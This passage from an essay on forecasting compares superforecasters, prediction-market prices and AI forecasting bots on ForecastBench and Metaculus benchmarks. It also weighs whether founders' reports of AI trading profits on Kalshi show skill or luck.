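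The correction is necessary with so many forecasters, but it also makes a modest real advantage hard to detect. The superforecasters may therefore have been slightly more accurate than the market price, although this comparison can't establish that.

A forecast can also add information to the price without being more accurate than it. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, the price is 60 cents and a superforecaster says 80%. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.44, but their average is exactly right and has a better expected score of 0.42. Vaticinus Research, a little-known group, tested whether forecasts add information in this way in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, leading AI models added almost nothing to the price, and larger models did no better. Superforecasters added roughly ten times as much as the AI models.

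The human figure comes from a single round, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, it would extend what Dana and colleagues found among ordinary traders, whose stated beliefs improved on their own market's price. It still wouldn't show how much superforecasters could earn by trading, since none of them had to find a seller or decide how much to bet.

### AI forecasters in tournaments

In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* reported that one AI system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the same result for several systems.

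Good Judgment reasonably objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts often. It also notes that forecasts by one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. A model that copies an accurate price gets a good Brier score, but its forecasts can't be used to trade at a profit because they don't differ from the price.

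Metaculus has a more recent human benchmark, in which ten of its professional forecasters, called Pros, answer some of the same questions as AI bots each season. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method for early 2026. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on 198 questions, then compared their combined forecast with the Pros' on 99 different ones. Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it. Bots forecast during the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' answers.

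For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred, so a negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
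| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 is like giving the right answer a 57% probability when the Pros give it 70%, and a score of −0.26 is like giving it 69.8%. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the −0.26 gap is far from statistically significant. Individual Pros still have an advantage over individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer.

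AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a system from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring 2026 cup. On 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these results to those of exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests.

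Cup rankings can overstate the skill of a bot that answers every question. *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives the example of a simple bot that Metaculus entered in the spring cup. It ranked 33rd against all 1,130 people and also 33rd against the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so nearly everyone it beat had skipped at least a quarter of the questions.

### AI forecasters as traders

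AI systems provide a new test of whether forecasting skill carries over to markets, because the same program can both enter a tournament and trade. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) relays reports of success from founders, which he believes. One told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another, from the company FutureSearch, reported beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

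Preseen, the subject of the Kalshi story, has also done well in tournaments. Besides placing third in the cup, it had the bots that finished second and fifth among 173 in Metaculus's spring contest. This is the best available sign that one system can both forecast well and make money, though the profit figure comes from the founder.

Turning $35 into $2 million means doubling the money almost 16 times, or about once every two weeks. Hugh, whose forecasts were always ten percentage points better than a 60-cent price, would need about 500 bets at the full Kelly stake. He would have to make more than two a day, with each settling before the next. Near the end he would be staking around $500,000 at a time, enough to change the price of many short-term contracts by a lot. An AI can follow thousands of markets, so it could instead spread its money over many bets at once. It might also profit by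 reacting quickly to news or by posting offers, and its total profit doesn't show which of these it did.

Luck could also produce such a story. If two million people each gambled $35 at fair odds until they had either $2 million or nothing, about 35 of them would succeed. Preseen's tournament results are separate evidence that its system is good, which makes luck a less likely explanation. For a company without such results, an account singled out after it made a fortune is very weak evidence of skill.

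Founders also have reasons to publicise a winning account and say nothing about losing ones, especially when seeking customers or investors. The tournaments list every entrant, including the bots that did badly, and so do the leaderboards mentioned earlier on which every AI system lost money. A company with better trading rules might do better than those systems. A fair test would require registering the accounts before trading starts, reporting all their results after fees, and scoring the same systems' probabilities on the same contracts.

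Even then, success may be hard to repeat as more AI systems trade. Alexander asked two of them for the chance that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system estimated 7%, Preseen's 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5% to 10%. If all three were trading, the first to correct a wrong price would take most of the profit.
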